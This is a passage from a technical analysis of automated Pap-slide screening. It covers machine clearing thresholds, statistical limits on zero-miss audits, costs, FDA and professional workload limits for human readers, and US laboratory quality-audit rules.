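The method guarantees the 100% sensitivity in the strict row, because Cheng and colleagues set the threshold by the lowest score that any abnormal test slide received. Any scoring system, even one that assigned random numbers, would reach 100% sensitivity this way. The 49.3% is the informative figure, because random scores would exclude hardly any normal slides. But it depends on the single lowest-scoring abnormal slide. One more abnormal slide with a very low score could have cut it sharply, and Cheng and colleagues note that the share would vary between test groups.

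We can roughly estimate how such a threshold would perform later. If a laboratory receives one more abnormal slide from the same population, each of the 448 abnormal slides is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new slide has a 1 in 448 chance of falling below the threshold. That would be a good result, but the estimate assumes the same population, which excludes slides from another hospital or from HPV-positive women, on whom this network did worse. The reference was also the experts' reading of cells, so the calculation does not directly estimate the chance of missing CIN2+.

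In a proper test, the developers choose the threshold on one set of slides, write it down, and then apply it unchanged to slides from other laboratories. The result will usually look less tidy, perhaps 45% of normal slides cleared and two abnormal ones missed, but a laboratory can use it for planning.

Many newer results are also hard to use because the studies tested a different task. The deep-learning system in the Chinese crossover trial described earlier was accurate enough for an assistant whose advice a person can overrule. If a laboratory used the same cut-off to clear slides, it would archive about 8,000 of 10,000 slides, including 41 of the 500 abnormal ones. The 2025 model that researchers compared with senior cytopathologists would leave 12% of the disease unread at its published cut-off. Both systems could probably clear a smaller share of slides much more safely, but someone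 would have to set a lower cut-off and test it on new slides.

### What zero misses can prove

Suppose a laboratory reads 3,000 cleared slides and finds no disease. The true miss rate need not be zero. If a fraction p of cleared slides contain disease, the chance that none of n randomly chosen slides does is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a sample of n cleared slides contains no misses, the usual 95% upper limit on p, the share of all cleared slides that are misses, is the value at which the chance of such a sample falls to 5%. That chance is about e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 3,000 slides, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so a laboratory that clears 22,000 slides a year could still be missing up to 22 cases a year.

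| Cleared slides read, no disease found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Chance of finding none if the true rate is 0.21% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

The last column uses the rate from MAVARIC. A laboratory that read only 300 cleared slides would probably find no misses, even if its machine missed abnormal slides at that rate.

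The rule also assumes that the check finds all the disease. If readers catch only 79% of it, the laboratory needs about 3,800 clean slides to support the same claim. MAVARIC recorded manual reading at eight or nine slides an hour, so reading that many would take about 450 hours. The slides must also represent the period in question, because a clean sample from the first Welsh phase would not have revealed what happened in the second.

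### What clearing saves

Kitchener and colleagues reported that clearing saved money. Their costing compares manual reading with FocalPoint used to clear slides, without a rapid check afterwards.

| | Manual reading | FocalPoint with clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost per slide | £2.63 | £1.39 |
| Preparation and equipment per slide | £2.66 | £3.62 |
| Total per slide | £5.29 | £5.01 |
| Total per woman, including later care | £36.02 | £34.27 |
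| CIN2+ found per 1,000 women | 13.09 | 12.42 |

For every 1,000 women, the service saves £1,750 but finds 0.67 fewer cases, a saving of about £2,600 for each additional case missed. This is close to the £2,500 at which Kitchener and colleagues judged that manual reading becomes better value.

This does not seem to be the cost of clearing alone, because staff costs fall by almost half although the machine clears only 22% of slides. With a rapid check added, the staff cost is £1.46, the same figure that Kitchener and colleagues give elsewhere for guided reading with FocalPoint. The costing therefore seems to be based on people reading the remaining slides with the machine's guidance, which would also explain why the loss of CIN2+ is 5% here rather than 3.1%. If people read the remaining slides by hand, clearing 22% of them would save at most 58p a slide in staff time, less than the extra 96p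 for preparation and equipment.

The Welsh calculation gave a similar result. The machines would cost £420,000 a year and clear 46,042 slides, or £9.12 per cleared slide. Each cleared slide would save £6.34 of staff time at normal pay, or £8.67 at overtime rates. Nuttall expected no net saving, even after counting a small gain from faster quality checks. He also heard that some staff distrusted the machine and made the rapid check almost a second full reading, which would cancel out the time saved.

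Clearing makes more sense when the laboratory is short of staff rather than money. In the example of 100,000 women, reading the 22,000 cleared slides by hand would take about 2,600 hours and find 46 cases, or one every 56 hours. Reading the other 78,000 finds a case about every six hours, so a laboratory with a backlog would find more disease sooner by reading those first. According to Nuttall, several British laboratories could not have kept screening without the clearing function. Staff are still scarce. The Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS), a British professional body, cites a survey that found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology-related posts in England, Scotland and Wales.

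### Is a machine's miss worse than a person's?

LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples* reports that Britain's national screening programme approved machine clearing of slides after MAVARIC, according to an announcement by the supplier, Source BioScience. The programme's guidance, *Cervical screening* (2013), covered calibration, testing and quality checks. The government later withdrew the guidance because the programme no longer used the equipment.

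A missed cancer does a woman the same harm whether a person or a machine missed it. If screening finds more disease overall with clearing, it is hard to defend preferring human misses on medical grounds. Some people would still object to clearing, even if it missed no more disease than a reader does. A woman who has a Pap test probably assumes that someone will look at her cells.

A better reason to demand more of the machine is that its errors may affect more slides and recur in the same woman. A tired reader affects only the slides they read, and their colleagues have different weaknesses. In Wales, one calibration served four laboratories, so a single fault could have affected all of them. If the machine scores a woman's slide low because her abnormal cells are small and sparse, it may do so again three years later, and repeat screening would then protect her less.

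Legal responsibility also changes when nobody reads a slide. If a reader misses abnormal cells, experts can examine the slide and argue about whether a competent person should have seen them. With an unread slide, the dispute would presumably be about why the laboratory trusted the machine, how it calibrated it and whether it kept excluded slides out. The wrongly cleared Welsh slides included single small abnormal cells that Nuttall describes as the "litigation" type. Readers miss such cells too, but a laboratory that had archived the slide unread could not say that a trained person had looked and made an honest mistake.

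A laboratory can at least tell doctors which slides nobody has read. In Alberta, DynaLIFEDX's *Gynecological Cytology Automated Screening Device* (2010) told doctors that FocalPoint would release about 20% of specimens without review by a cytotechnologist, and that the final report would identify each one. Those reports would not mention whether the sample included cells from the cervical canal, which readers normally note. A doctor who saw that a slide had not been read could ask for someone to read it because of the woman's symptoms or history.

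## Setting a safe workload for the human readers

People still read the slides that a machine doesn't clear, and laboratories often buy guided reading so that each person can read more of them. Elsheikh (2015), a pathologist who led a professional task force on reading workloads, calls higher productivity the most striking result of using these machines. The danger is that readers save time by looking less carefully. The FDA had to decide how far to raise the legal limit of 100 slides a day for readers who use a machine.

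### Where the limits of 200 and 170 came from

The FDA set the first limit at 200 slides a day for the ThinPrep imager and later set a limit of 170 for FocalPoint's guided version. Both numbers came from the approval trials, but no reader in either trial read at those rates for a full day.

*Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, an FDA presentation (Faison, 2012), explains the method. The trials recorded each reader's daily slides and hours. The calculation excluded days of less than four hours and readers whose accuracy dropped. It then took an hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile of those remaining and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

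Most readers in these trials worked short days. Elsheikh reports in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that six of the eight readers in the ThinPrep trial averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours a day. The fastest had a calculated rate of 230 slides a day but worked only 4.2 hours, and so read about 120. At the laboratory where readers averaged 7.8 hours, the daily rate was 109. In the FocalPoint trial, no reader averaged more than five hours.

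Leaving out inaccurate readers stops careless speed from raising the limit. But it also bases the limit on people who stay accurate when they work fast, although a safety limit matters most for everyone else. Faison defended the extrapolation as a way to find an upper limit, but not as a guide to everyday productivity. Laboratories don't seem to have made that distinction. Robert Bredt, a laboratory director and inspector, told Paxton that supervisors set the limit at the legal maximum for 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists, although they are supposed to choose a limit for each person.

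### How long a reader has for each field

Elsheikh's task force, which the American Society of Cytopathology set up in 2009, calculated how much time a reader would have for each slide at 200 slides a day. Eight hours contain 28,800 seconds, or 144 per slide. Handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds, and checking and entering records takes 43. That leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. The last column below shows the same calculation for seven hours of reading, which is closer to a real shift with breaks.

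| Slides a day | Seconds left for the fields, 8 hours | Seconds per field, 8 hours | Seconds per field, 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 101 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 197 | 9.0 | 7.3 |

Any full manual review has to come out of the same time, and FDA allowed for this in its calculation. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides needed a full review, and FDA assumed that each one took 4.8 minutes, as in manual reading. Faison calculated that this left 81 seconds per slide for the field review, which is less than the 91 seconds the task force allows for handling and records alone. This is partly because readers in the trial did not do the detailed record checks that they do in routine work.

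A couple of seconds per field may still be enough, since people reading by hand get through about three views a second. But most of those views contain nothing of interest, while the machine picks its 22 fields because they look suspicious. We can't work out from the manual speed how long a reader needs for these fields, so researchers had to test what readers missed when they worked faster.

### What happened when readers sped up

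Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, followed three cytotechnologists, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, for eight weeks at a laboratory in Indianapolis. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, and then aimed for about 15% more for two weeks. They had no other duties, and colleagues reread every slide.

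Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three readers and FocalPoint over six weeks. Their results appeared as a conference abstract, which Elsheikh summarises.

| Study and pace | Slides a day | Slides given a full review | Slides reported abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep, usual pace | 88 | 25.2% | 10.4% |
| ThinPrep, as fast as felt safe | 103 | About 21% | 9.2% |
| ThinPrep, fastest | 118 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
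| FocalPoint, usual pace | 77 | 38% | 15.5% |
| FocalPoint, fastest | 114 | 19% | 10.5% |

In both studies, readers sped up, searched fewer whole slides and reported fewer abnormalities. In the ThinPrep study, the average time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. At the pace shown in the middle row, the readers believed that their work was still sound. The drop from 10.4% to 9.2% could be chance, but it does not support the idea that readers can tell when they have started to miss things.

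#### Problems with the numbers

The ThinPrep paper gives inconsistent figures for the fastest stage. The three readers' figures add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%. The combined table lists 300 abnormal slides and a rate of 8.3%, but 300 out of 3,107 is 9.7%. The fall from 10.4% is probably real if the correct rate is 8.6% (p is about 0.02), but it could easily be chance if the rate is 9.7%.

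The evidence on false negatives is also thin. The colleagues who reread the slides found 11 misses from the usual pace and 21 from the fastest, so the false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (p = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues point out that rereading finds only about 30% of misses, and that tripling both counts makes the difference highly significant. Tripling is a reasonable way to estimate the true number of misses, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the rereading found only 32.

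For FocalPoint, Elsheikh's summary gives a rise from 1% to 6.9% and labels it a 60% increase. That rise is almost sevenfold, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. A starting rate of 4.3% would fit the other two, but that is a guess.

It is also unclear how much it mattered that faster readers reported fewer abnormal slides. In the ThinPrep study, almost all of the fall was in atypical slides, the mildest category. The share of these that tested positive for HPV rose from 48% to 59%, and Elsheikh takes this as a sign that hurried readers needed stronger evidence before calling a slide atypical. That seems right, but HPV-positive atypical slides did not become less common. Readers reported 89 in 2,795 slides (3.2%) at the usual pace and 102 in 3,107 (3.3%) at the fastest. If these counts are correct, the atypical slides that readers stopped reporting were mostly HPV-negative ones,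 which carry much less risk.

Readers reported 24 high-grade slides at each pace, which the paper gives as a fall in the rate from 0.9% to 0.7%. That difference is far too small to establish with so few slides. A study would need about 31,000 slides at each pace to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the whole Indianapolis study had 9,667.

#### What six readers can establish

The two studies cover six people over six to eight weeks. The slow stage always came first, so a change in the patients could be mistaken for an effect of speed. The readers had little time to adapt and little feedback on their mistakes. In Indianapolis they also knew that someone would reread every slide, which may have made them less careful.

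Elsheikh argues that the findings are more convincing because they appeared in two laboratories with two machines. This is fair, although Elsheikh was an author of both studies and led the task force that relied on them. The findings also fit a review of ThinPrep studies, described by Elsheikh, which found that the imager consistently helped readers detect high-grade disease at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above 103. The exact turning point is doubtful, but this evidence makes a workload of 200 slides a day hard to defend.

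### What the readers said about the work

Elsheikh and colleagues interviewed the three readers four days after the study. The readers had been comfortable at the first pace and thought they could keep it up. To go faster, they stopped glancing beyond the edges of the 22 fields, a habit their laboratory encouraged. They also treated cell changes that looked like irritation as normal, although these would usually have prompted a full review. Two of them worked with a timer.

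They also stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, became unfriendly to their coworkers, and described the experience as mental abuse. None of them thought they could routinely work at the faster speeds.

The researchers told the readers that the targets were expectations, not quotas, but the readers set themselves quotas anyway. A laboratory that publishes a number and calls it optional should probably expect its readers to treat it as a quota.

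Khalbuss and colleagues, by contrast, say that guided systems improve job satisfaction. Both accounts could be true at different reading speeds. In the MAVARIC trial, though, readers complained that guided reading was monotonous.

The British readers' gain of 60% to 80% in slides per day was larger than usual. Ann Moriarty, who chaired a national committee on cytopathology, told Paxton that most studies found increases of 30% to 50%. A laboratory that plans for its readers to double their output, as the limit of 200 seems to allow, will probably be disappointed or have to push them.

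### Counting a day's work

Under the original labels, laboratories were to count each slide once, whether the reader looked only at the selected fields or also searched the whole slide. This worked only if full reviews were no more common than in the trials. Faison gives the example of a reader who looks at 200 slides and fully reviews 100 of them. The total is within the old limit, but the full reviews alone reach the legal limit of 100 slides for manual reading.

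In July 2010, FDA replaced this with one rule for both machines. It measures work in slide equivalents:

- fields only: 0.5
- full manual review only: 1
- fields followed by a full manual review: 1.5

The total may not exceed 100 slides in a workday of at least eight hours. FDA approved the revised ThinPrep labelling that September, according to *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*.

One of FDA's examples is a reader who works both by hand and with a machine.

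| Slides | Weight | Slide equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 conventional smears, by hand | 1 | 15 |
| 20 liquid-based slides, by hand | 1 | 20 |
| 60 machine-guided, fields only | 0.5 | 30 |
| 20 machine-guided, fields and full review | 1.5 | 30 |
| Total: 115 slides | | 95 |

This reader could look at the fields of 10 more slides if none needed a full review. But if 10 of the 60 fields-only slides had needed one, the total would have been 105, over the limit. Nobody knows at the start of a shift how many slides will need a full review, so a supervisor has to plan for a total below the limit.

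FDA estimated that reviewing the fields takes 1.35 minutes, which is 0.28 of the 4.8 minutes for a manual slide, so fields plus a full review come to 1.28. It rounded these weights up to 0.5 and 1.5 to make them easy to use and to add a margin of safety. With full reviews on 22% of slides, as in the ThinPrep trial, the average weight is 0.72 and the daily maximum is about 139 slides instead of 200. With full reviews on 31%, as in the FocalPoint trial, the maximum is about 123 instead of 170. A reader can reach 200 only on a day when no slide needs a full review.

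The limit is also lower for people who work fewer hours, so someone who reads for four hours may count only 50 slide equivalents. Bredt told Paxton that laboratories often overlook this and that he had never seen one catch a reader who had exceeded the limit. When inspectors find a day when a reader exceeded it, the laboratory has to reread all of that person's slides. Some states are stricter. California limits readers to 80 slides a day, and New York has proposed the same limit.

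CDC later timed 102 readers. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), another FDA presentation, reported that about 100 slides would fit into eight hours at the median time for a full manual review. At the slower 75th-percentile time, the legal limit might need to be lowered. The old figure of 100 therefore seems realistic for a typical slide, though it allows no time for breaks.

Gutierrez proposed giving each reader personal weights, which the machine would update every few weeks from that reader's recent times. This would help careful readers, whose slides would count for more. But it could also reward hurrying, because a reader who sped up would get lower weights and so a higher limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. The FDA still used fixed weights when it authorised Genius in 2024.

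### The stricter professional advice

The American Society of Cytopathology published its task force's workload recommendations in September 2011. The task force recommended that a reader spend no more than seven hours a day on Pap slides and that a laboratory average no more than 70 slide equivalents per reader per day. It also recommended that readers fully review at least 15% of machine-guided slides, or twice the share of slides they report as abnormal, whichever is greater. A laboratory that reports 5% of slides as abnormal would need full reviews on 15%, and one that reports 10% would need 20%.

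The figure of 70 is an average for the laboratory, so a fast and accurate reader may exceed it. It corresponds to 100 actual slides if 20 of them need a full review, since 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70.

Applying FDA's weights to the two speed studies shows why the society set its limit where it did. The ThinPrep readers went from about 66 slide equivalents a day to 83, and the FocalPoint readers from about 67 to 79. Both groups started just under the society's limit and finished above it, but stayed well below FDA's limit of 100. If the losses in those studies were real, a laboratory could have the same losses without breaking the law.

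The minimum for full reviews is less useful as a warning. At their fastest, the ThinPrep readers still fully reviewed 20.1% of slides, more than twice their abnormal rate of 8.3%, so they would have met it. A reader who overlooks abnormal slides also needs fewer full reviews to comply, because the minimum depends on the abnormal rate that the reader reports. The rule would catch an extreme case, such as an Irish laboratory that fully reviewed only 3% of slides.

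The advice would have required little change at most laboratories that answered a 2010 survey. All 13 hospital laboratories averaged no more than 100 slides a day per reader, counting every slide as one. Among the 18 others, about 42% averaged more than 100. The survey covered only about 5% of the workforce, and Elsheikh notes that few large commercial laboratories took part, so it probably missed many of the laboratories with the heaviest workloads.

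Several professional bodies endorsed the recommendations. The cytotechnologists' society, ASCT, supported the seven-hour day and said in *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) that a limit of 70 may be more appropriate than 100. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, agreed that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but argued that changing the numbers was not enough. The speed studies support Gill's argument, since three people reading the same number of slides can take very different shortcuts.

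### Why a Genius case counts as half a slide

FDA counts each Genius case as 0.5 slides toward a reader's workload, and adds 1 if the reader also searches the full glass slide. FDA justifies the 0.5 count by saying that readers in the approval trial diagnosed cases accurately and more efficiently than with a full manual review. The published summary gives no manual reading times, so outsiders can't check how much time readers saved.

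The same weight of 0.5 allows readers to review more slides a day on Genius than on the older machines. A slide that looks abnormal on the ThinPrep imager counts as 1.5 because it needs a full review. An abnormal Genius case usually still counts as 0.5 because the reader can make the diagnosis on the screen. If 20% of slides look abnormal, the ThinPrep limit is about 143 slides a day, while the Genius limit is 200 unless the reader goes back to the glass slides.

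FDA also looked at whether slower readers were more accurate. The 12 cytotechnologists in the trial had median review times of 46 to 148 seconds per case. Review time explained 0.3% of the variation in their sensitivity and 18% of the variation in specificity. FDA concluded that the data did not indicate that review time affected how well readers recognised slides with ASC-US or worse.

This is weak evidence about workload. With 12 readers, time would have to explain about a third of the variation for the result to be statistically significant. The comparison is also between different people, and a skilled reader may be both fast and accurate, which would hide the harm that rushing does to that reader's accuracy. To measure that harm, researchers would have to vary each reader's pace, as Elsheikh and Levi did. The trial's readers also weren't working on it full time, so little can be inferred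 from their times about the 200th case of a day.

The times suggest that 200 cases can physically fit into eight hours. A weight of 0.5 allows 144 seconds per case, and only one reader had a median above that. But the median doesn't show how long difficult cases take. For one reader, the slowest 5% of cases took more than 10 minutes each.

### New timing evidence from one American laboratory

*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Genius at ProPath, a large laboratory in Dallas. Two pairs, each with a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, read 1,500 consecutive cases with Genius and with the ThinPrep imager. One pair started with Genius and the other with the imager. The cytotechnologists averaged 65 seconds per case with Genius and 133 with the imager. Genius also reduced the time staff spent moving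 glass slides from over five hours a day to just over one.

At 65 seconds each, 200 cases would take 3.6 hours, or six hours with the task force's 43 seconds per case for records. The legal limit may therefore restrict how many cases readers can review with Genius, whereas with the older machines the work itself usually did.

Readers were faster with Genius but raised more false alarms, at least when judged against the laboratory's original diagnoses. They agreed with 92.0% of the normal results when they used Genius and 96.1% when they used the imager. With Genius they agreed with more of the abnormal results (85.1% compared with 75.9%), but there were only 87 of these and the difference could be due to chance. The readers were new to Genius, which may explain some of the false alarms.

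Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, then used records of 512,177 cases to follow the laboratory's routine work before and after it adopted Genius in August 2024. The average number of cases per cytotechnologist per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7. Of eight readers tracked individually, six averaged more than 100 a day afterwards, and one reader's average rose from 61 to 122.

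These readers reported more abnormalities as they sped up, unlike those in the earlier speed studies. The share of cases signed out as ASC-US rose from 3.0% to 4.1%, and ASC-H or worse rose from 0.5% to 0.6%. This suggests that the old threshold of about 100 slides may not apply to a gallery. But the laboratory switched to Genius and raised the pace at the same time, so readers might have found even more abnormalities using Genius at 75 cases a day. The researchers did not check the extra abnormal results against biopsies, and the earlier test at the same laboratory suggests that some were false alarms. The four readers with the largest gains were also fairly new to the job and would have become faster anyway.

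Hologic employees co-wrote both papers. A more convincing test would use Genius throughout, randomly assign each reader to lighter and heavier days, and compare how much confirmed precancer they found on each kind of day.

The pathologists' workload rose even more steeply. Together they reviewed 145 cases a day, up from 106, and fewer of them were on duty, so the average for each pathologist nearly doubled, from 24.5 to 47.3. The federal limit covers pathologists when they do the first reading or recheck negative slides, but it does not cap how many suspected abnormalities they confirm or reject in a day.

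## Auditing the system in routine use

Once a machine is in daily use, the laboratory has to keep checking whether the machine and the human readers are missing disease. In the United States, one regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires most of these checks. Regulators wrote it mainly with human readers in mind, so some of the checks don't cover slides that a machine has cleared.

### Calibration and rejected slides

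The regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for an automated device. CMS (2025), the federal agency that enforces the laboratory rules, adds in its guidance for inspectors that laboratories must test their stains daily and must not use a fixative or reagent intended for one company's liquid-based instrument on another's. A change in the stain can matter more when a machine scores how dark each nucleus is.

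The FocalPoint manual (BD, 2022) includes a procedure for calibrating the microscope stage. A misaligned stage can take the reader to a spot beside the selected cells, and the reader may call the slide normal without having seen them.

Staff can also archive the wrong slide. They use the machine's printout to pull out the slides that need reading, so a mix-up can send an abnormal slide to the archive even though the machine scored it correctly. CMS tells inspectors to ask how a laboratory makes sure it archives the correct slides. One good answer would be to scan the barcode of every archived slide and check it against the machine's list, then against a list of high-risk women. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* gives examples of high-risk women, including those with HIV, an earlier diagnosis of HPV or precancer, or bleeding after menopause.

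A laboratory can easily track the share of slides that the machine rejects, and a change in that share may signal a problem. The ThinPrep imager could not read 7.1% of slides in its approval trial. A laboratory with the same usual rate would expect 71 rejections in 1,000 slides, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 95. If the laboratory had 120, staff should look for air bubbles, badly fitted coverslips or a fault in the scanner. They should also investigate a sudden fall, because the machine may be accepting slides that it should reject.

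### Rescreening slides called normal

Before the results go out, a second qualified person must reread at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists called negative. New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Cytopathology Standards* (2016) confirms that the 10% applies to each cytotechnologist separately. The laboratory must choose the cases at random and include some from women at higher risk. CMS says the cytotechnologists should not know which slides will be chosen.

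A hypothetical laboratory has 50,000 slides that readers called negative, but 200 of them are truly abnormal. A random 10% sample contains 5,000 slides, about 20 of them abnormal. If the rescreener catches 80% of those 20, the laboratory finds 16 of its 200 misses and reports the other 184 as normal.

Even 16 is optimistic. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) used the AutoPap approval trial to measure how well people rescreen. In the random sample, rescreeners found only 11 of the slides with ASC-US or worse and missed 73%, more than three times the first readers' miss rate. Abnormal slides that one reader has already missed are probably harder than average, and a rescreener also expects almost every slide to be normal.

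When AutoPap chose the slides for a second reading, rescreeners missed 34% of the abnormal slides and found 80. By these figures, the random sample contained about 41 abnormal slides and the machine's selection about 121. The machine helped by giving the rescreeners more abnormal slides, and they also recognised a larger share of them. They may have looked harder because they knew the machine had ranked these slides as suspicious, or the abnormal cells may have been more obvious.

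The table applies these rates to the invented laboratory. It assumes that a third of the 200 missed slides fall in the highest-ranked 15%, which gives roughly the same ratio between the two samples as in the trial.

| Slides chosen for rescreening | Number reread | Abnormal slides among them | Found if people catch 80% | Found at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 5,000 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
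| Highest-ranked 15% | 7,500 | 67 | 53 | 44 |

In the trial, the machine-directed recheck lowered the laboratories' overall false-negative rate by 5.7 percentage points, or more than a quarter. The random recheck lowered it by less than one point. The evidence is thinner for LSIL or worse, where there were few cases. The random recheck found none of them, and the directed recheck still missed 58.8%. Wilbur had also led the AutoPap trial. Other machines have done less well. Relias Media's *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says* reports that the PAPNET study described earlier found the machine only slightly more accurate than rescreening by hand.

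#### A poor recheck makes the first reading look good

Laboratories often estimate their false-negative rate from the misses that rescreeners find. Gill points out that the worse the rescreening, the better the first reading appears. He gives three combinations that produce an apparent rate of about 5%, which CDC considered the lowest achievable. The table shows the calculations for a laboratory that rescreens every negative slide.

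| Abnormal slides caught at first reading | Misses caught by rescreening | Apparent false-negative rate | True false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 30% |

Gill also describes a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 slides in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. That is about 3,000 slides per reader. If one in 250 was truly abnormal, as in the invented example, each reader had missed about 12, and rescreeners who caught only 27% would have found about three of them. By chance, the rescreeners might then have found no errors by two or three of the 65 readers. Either half the staff were extraordinarily good or the rescreeners were overlooking nearly all the misses. A laboratory can find out which by mixing known abnormal slides in with the rest and counting how many the rescreeners catch.

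#### The 15% does not appear to replace the random 10%

AutoPap selects at least 15% of slides for a second reading, and in its trial this replaced the random 10% recheck. On the wording of the rules alone, a laboratory using it routinely should do both. The approval statement in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* doesn't mention the 10% rule, and the regulation requires random selection, whereas AutoPap selects slides by rank. CMS exempts laboratories in which only pathologists read slides, but lists no exemption for those that use a machine. A laboratory could argue that following the manufacturer's instructions is enough, but the regulation also requires it to meet the other applicable rules.

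The extra work is modest. Suppose a machine processes 10,000 slides, clears 2,500 and selects 1,500 for a second reading, and people call 7,000 of the uncleared slides negative. A random 10% of those negative slides is 700. About 150 of them will already be among the 1,500, so if one rereading can count for both purposes, the laboratory has to reread only about 550 more.

The random sample is also worth keeping, although it finds so little. If the machine doesn't recognise a certain kind of abnormal cell, it will rank slides with those cells low and never select them for a second reading, but a random sample will occasionally include such a slide.

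#### Cleared slides fall outside the 10%

The 10% rule covers cases that qualified individuals interpreted as negative. No individual has interpreted the slides that the machine cleared, so the rule doesn't seem to require anyone to review them. The regulation requires the sample to come from "the total caseload", which might support a broader interpretation, but the more natural one is that the rule is meant to check people's work.

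As a result, a laboratory where people read 75,000 slides and the machine clears 25,000 without human review must recheck thousands of the slides people have read and none of those the machine cleared. The inspectors' question about archiving gives laboratories a reason to read a random sample of the cleared slides anyway. The sample has to be large, for the reasons given earlier about zero misses.

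In their annual statistics, laboratories must count the negative cases that any rescreening changes to LSIL or worse, but the regulation doesn't require separate counts for slides the machine cleared and slides people read. A laboratory should keep separate counts anyway, since a few serious misses among the cleared slides would hardly change the combined total.

#### British rapid review

British laboratories traditionally used rapid review, in which a second person looks quickly over every slide called negative, often for about a minute. For the 50,000 slides in the example, that would take about 830 hours. Fully rescreening a random 5,000 of them would take about 590 hours at the manual reading speed in the MAVARIC trial.

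Because rapid review includes all 200 missed slides, the reviewer has to catch only 8% of them to match the 16 that a good rescreener finds in a random tenth, and that is a low rate even for a hurried look. Gill nevertheless says that rapid methods don't improve quality in a measurable and lasting way. When FocalPoint was used in Wales, however, people who rapidly checked cleared slides found 11 with high-grade changes, which counts against so sweeping a view. Rapid review is probably best at catching obvious abnormalities and worst at catching the few small cells that first readers also miss.

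### Comparing slides with tissue

When a slide report shows HSIL, adenocarcinoma or another cancer, the laboratory must compare it with the tissue report, if available, and determine why if the two disagree. The slide reader may have overstated the changes, or the doctor may have taken the biopsy from the wrong spot.

This check is much better at finding false alarms than misses, because it starts from slides that readers called seriously abnormal. Suppose a laboratory has biopsy results for 40 women with HSIL slides, and 32 (80%) show CIN2+. If the share fell to 60% after it adopted a new gallery, readers might be calling too many slides high grade. But with only 40 biopsies, the 95% interval around 80% runs from about 65% to 90%, so the laboratory would need several years of results, or a large fall, to be sure the share had really fallen.

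To find misses, a laboratory has to go beyond the legal minimum and review cases where a slide was read as normal but a later biopsy, which a positive HPV test may have prompted, showed CIN2+. With guided reading, it can also check whether the machine had selected the abnormal cells. Elsheikh reported that most false negatives had an abnormality in at least one selected field, which agrees with the British trial. A laboratory can check this only if it keeps a record of the fields or gallery that the reader saw.

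### Looking back five years

When a woman has HSIL or cancer, the laboratory must also review all the normal or negative slides it still has from her previous five years. If it finds a significant discrepancy that will affect her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue an amended report.

The look-back also covers cleared slides, since they were reported as negative. For many of them, it will be the first time a person has looked. The look-back also finds misses efficiently. In the invented example, a rescreener has to read 250 random slides to find an abnormal one, while a much larger share of earlier slides from women with serious disease will be abnormal.

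One respondent to the New York consultation thought the exercise nearly worthless, saying that it "does nothing to protect the patient" and teaches staff little. The New York State Department of Health replied only that federal law requires it. The respondent is mostly right about protecting the patient, because by then the doctor already knows about the disease. But the claim that staff learn little seems wrong for a laboratory that uses a machine, because the laboratory can learn whether the machine or a reader missed the earlier signs. The respondent also noted that screening intervals are getting longer. A woman tested every year may have five earlier slides in the window, but one tested every three years will usually have only one.

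### Monitoring each reader

Laboratories must compare each reader's results with those of the whole laboratory, explain any discrepancies and take corrective action where appropriate. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) requires a review of each reader's workload limit every three months, instead of every six months, during the first year with a semi-automated device. It would also raise the state's current maximum of 80 Pap slides a day to the federal maximum of 100.

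The most useful figure is the share of slides that a reader reports as abnormal, but chance affects it considerably. Suppose a reader reports 3.5% of slides as abnormal and colleagues report 5% of their 18,000. The difference could easily be due to chance if the reader has read only 200 slides (p is about 0.3), but is unlikely to be if the reader has read 2,000 (p is about 0.003). Gill recommends a chi-square test for this calculation and says that laboratories without one can discipline people unfairly. In a laboratory with 20 readers, one will on average fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The comparison also requires readers to have a similar mix of slides, since someone whose slides come mostly from a colposcopy clinic should report more abnormalities.

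With guided reading, supervisors should also track how often each person searches the whole slide. Elsheikh reports that in a 2010 survey, 25% of non-hospital laboratories and 20% of hospital laboratories fully reviewed less than the professional minimum of 15% of slides. If a reader's full reviews and abnormal reports both fall while their daily slide count rises, the most likely explanation is that they are hurrying, as in the workload studies.

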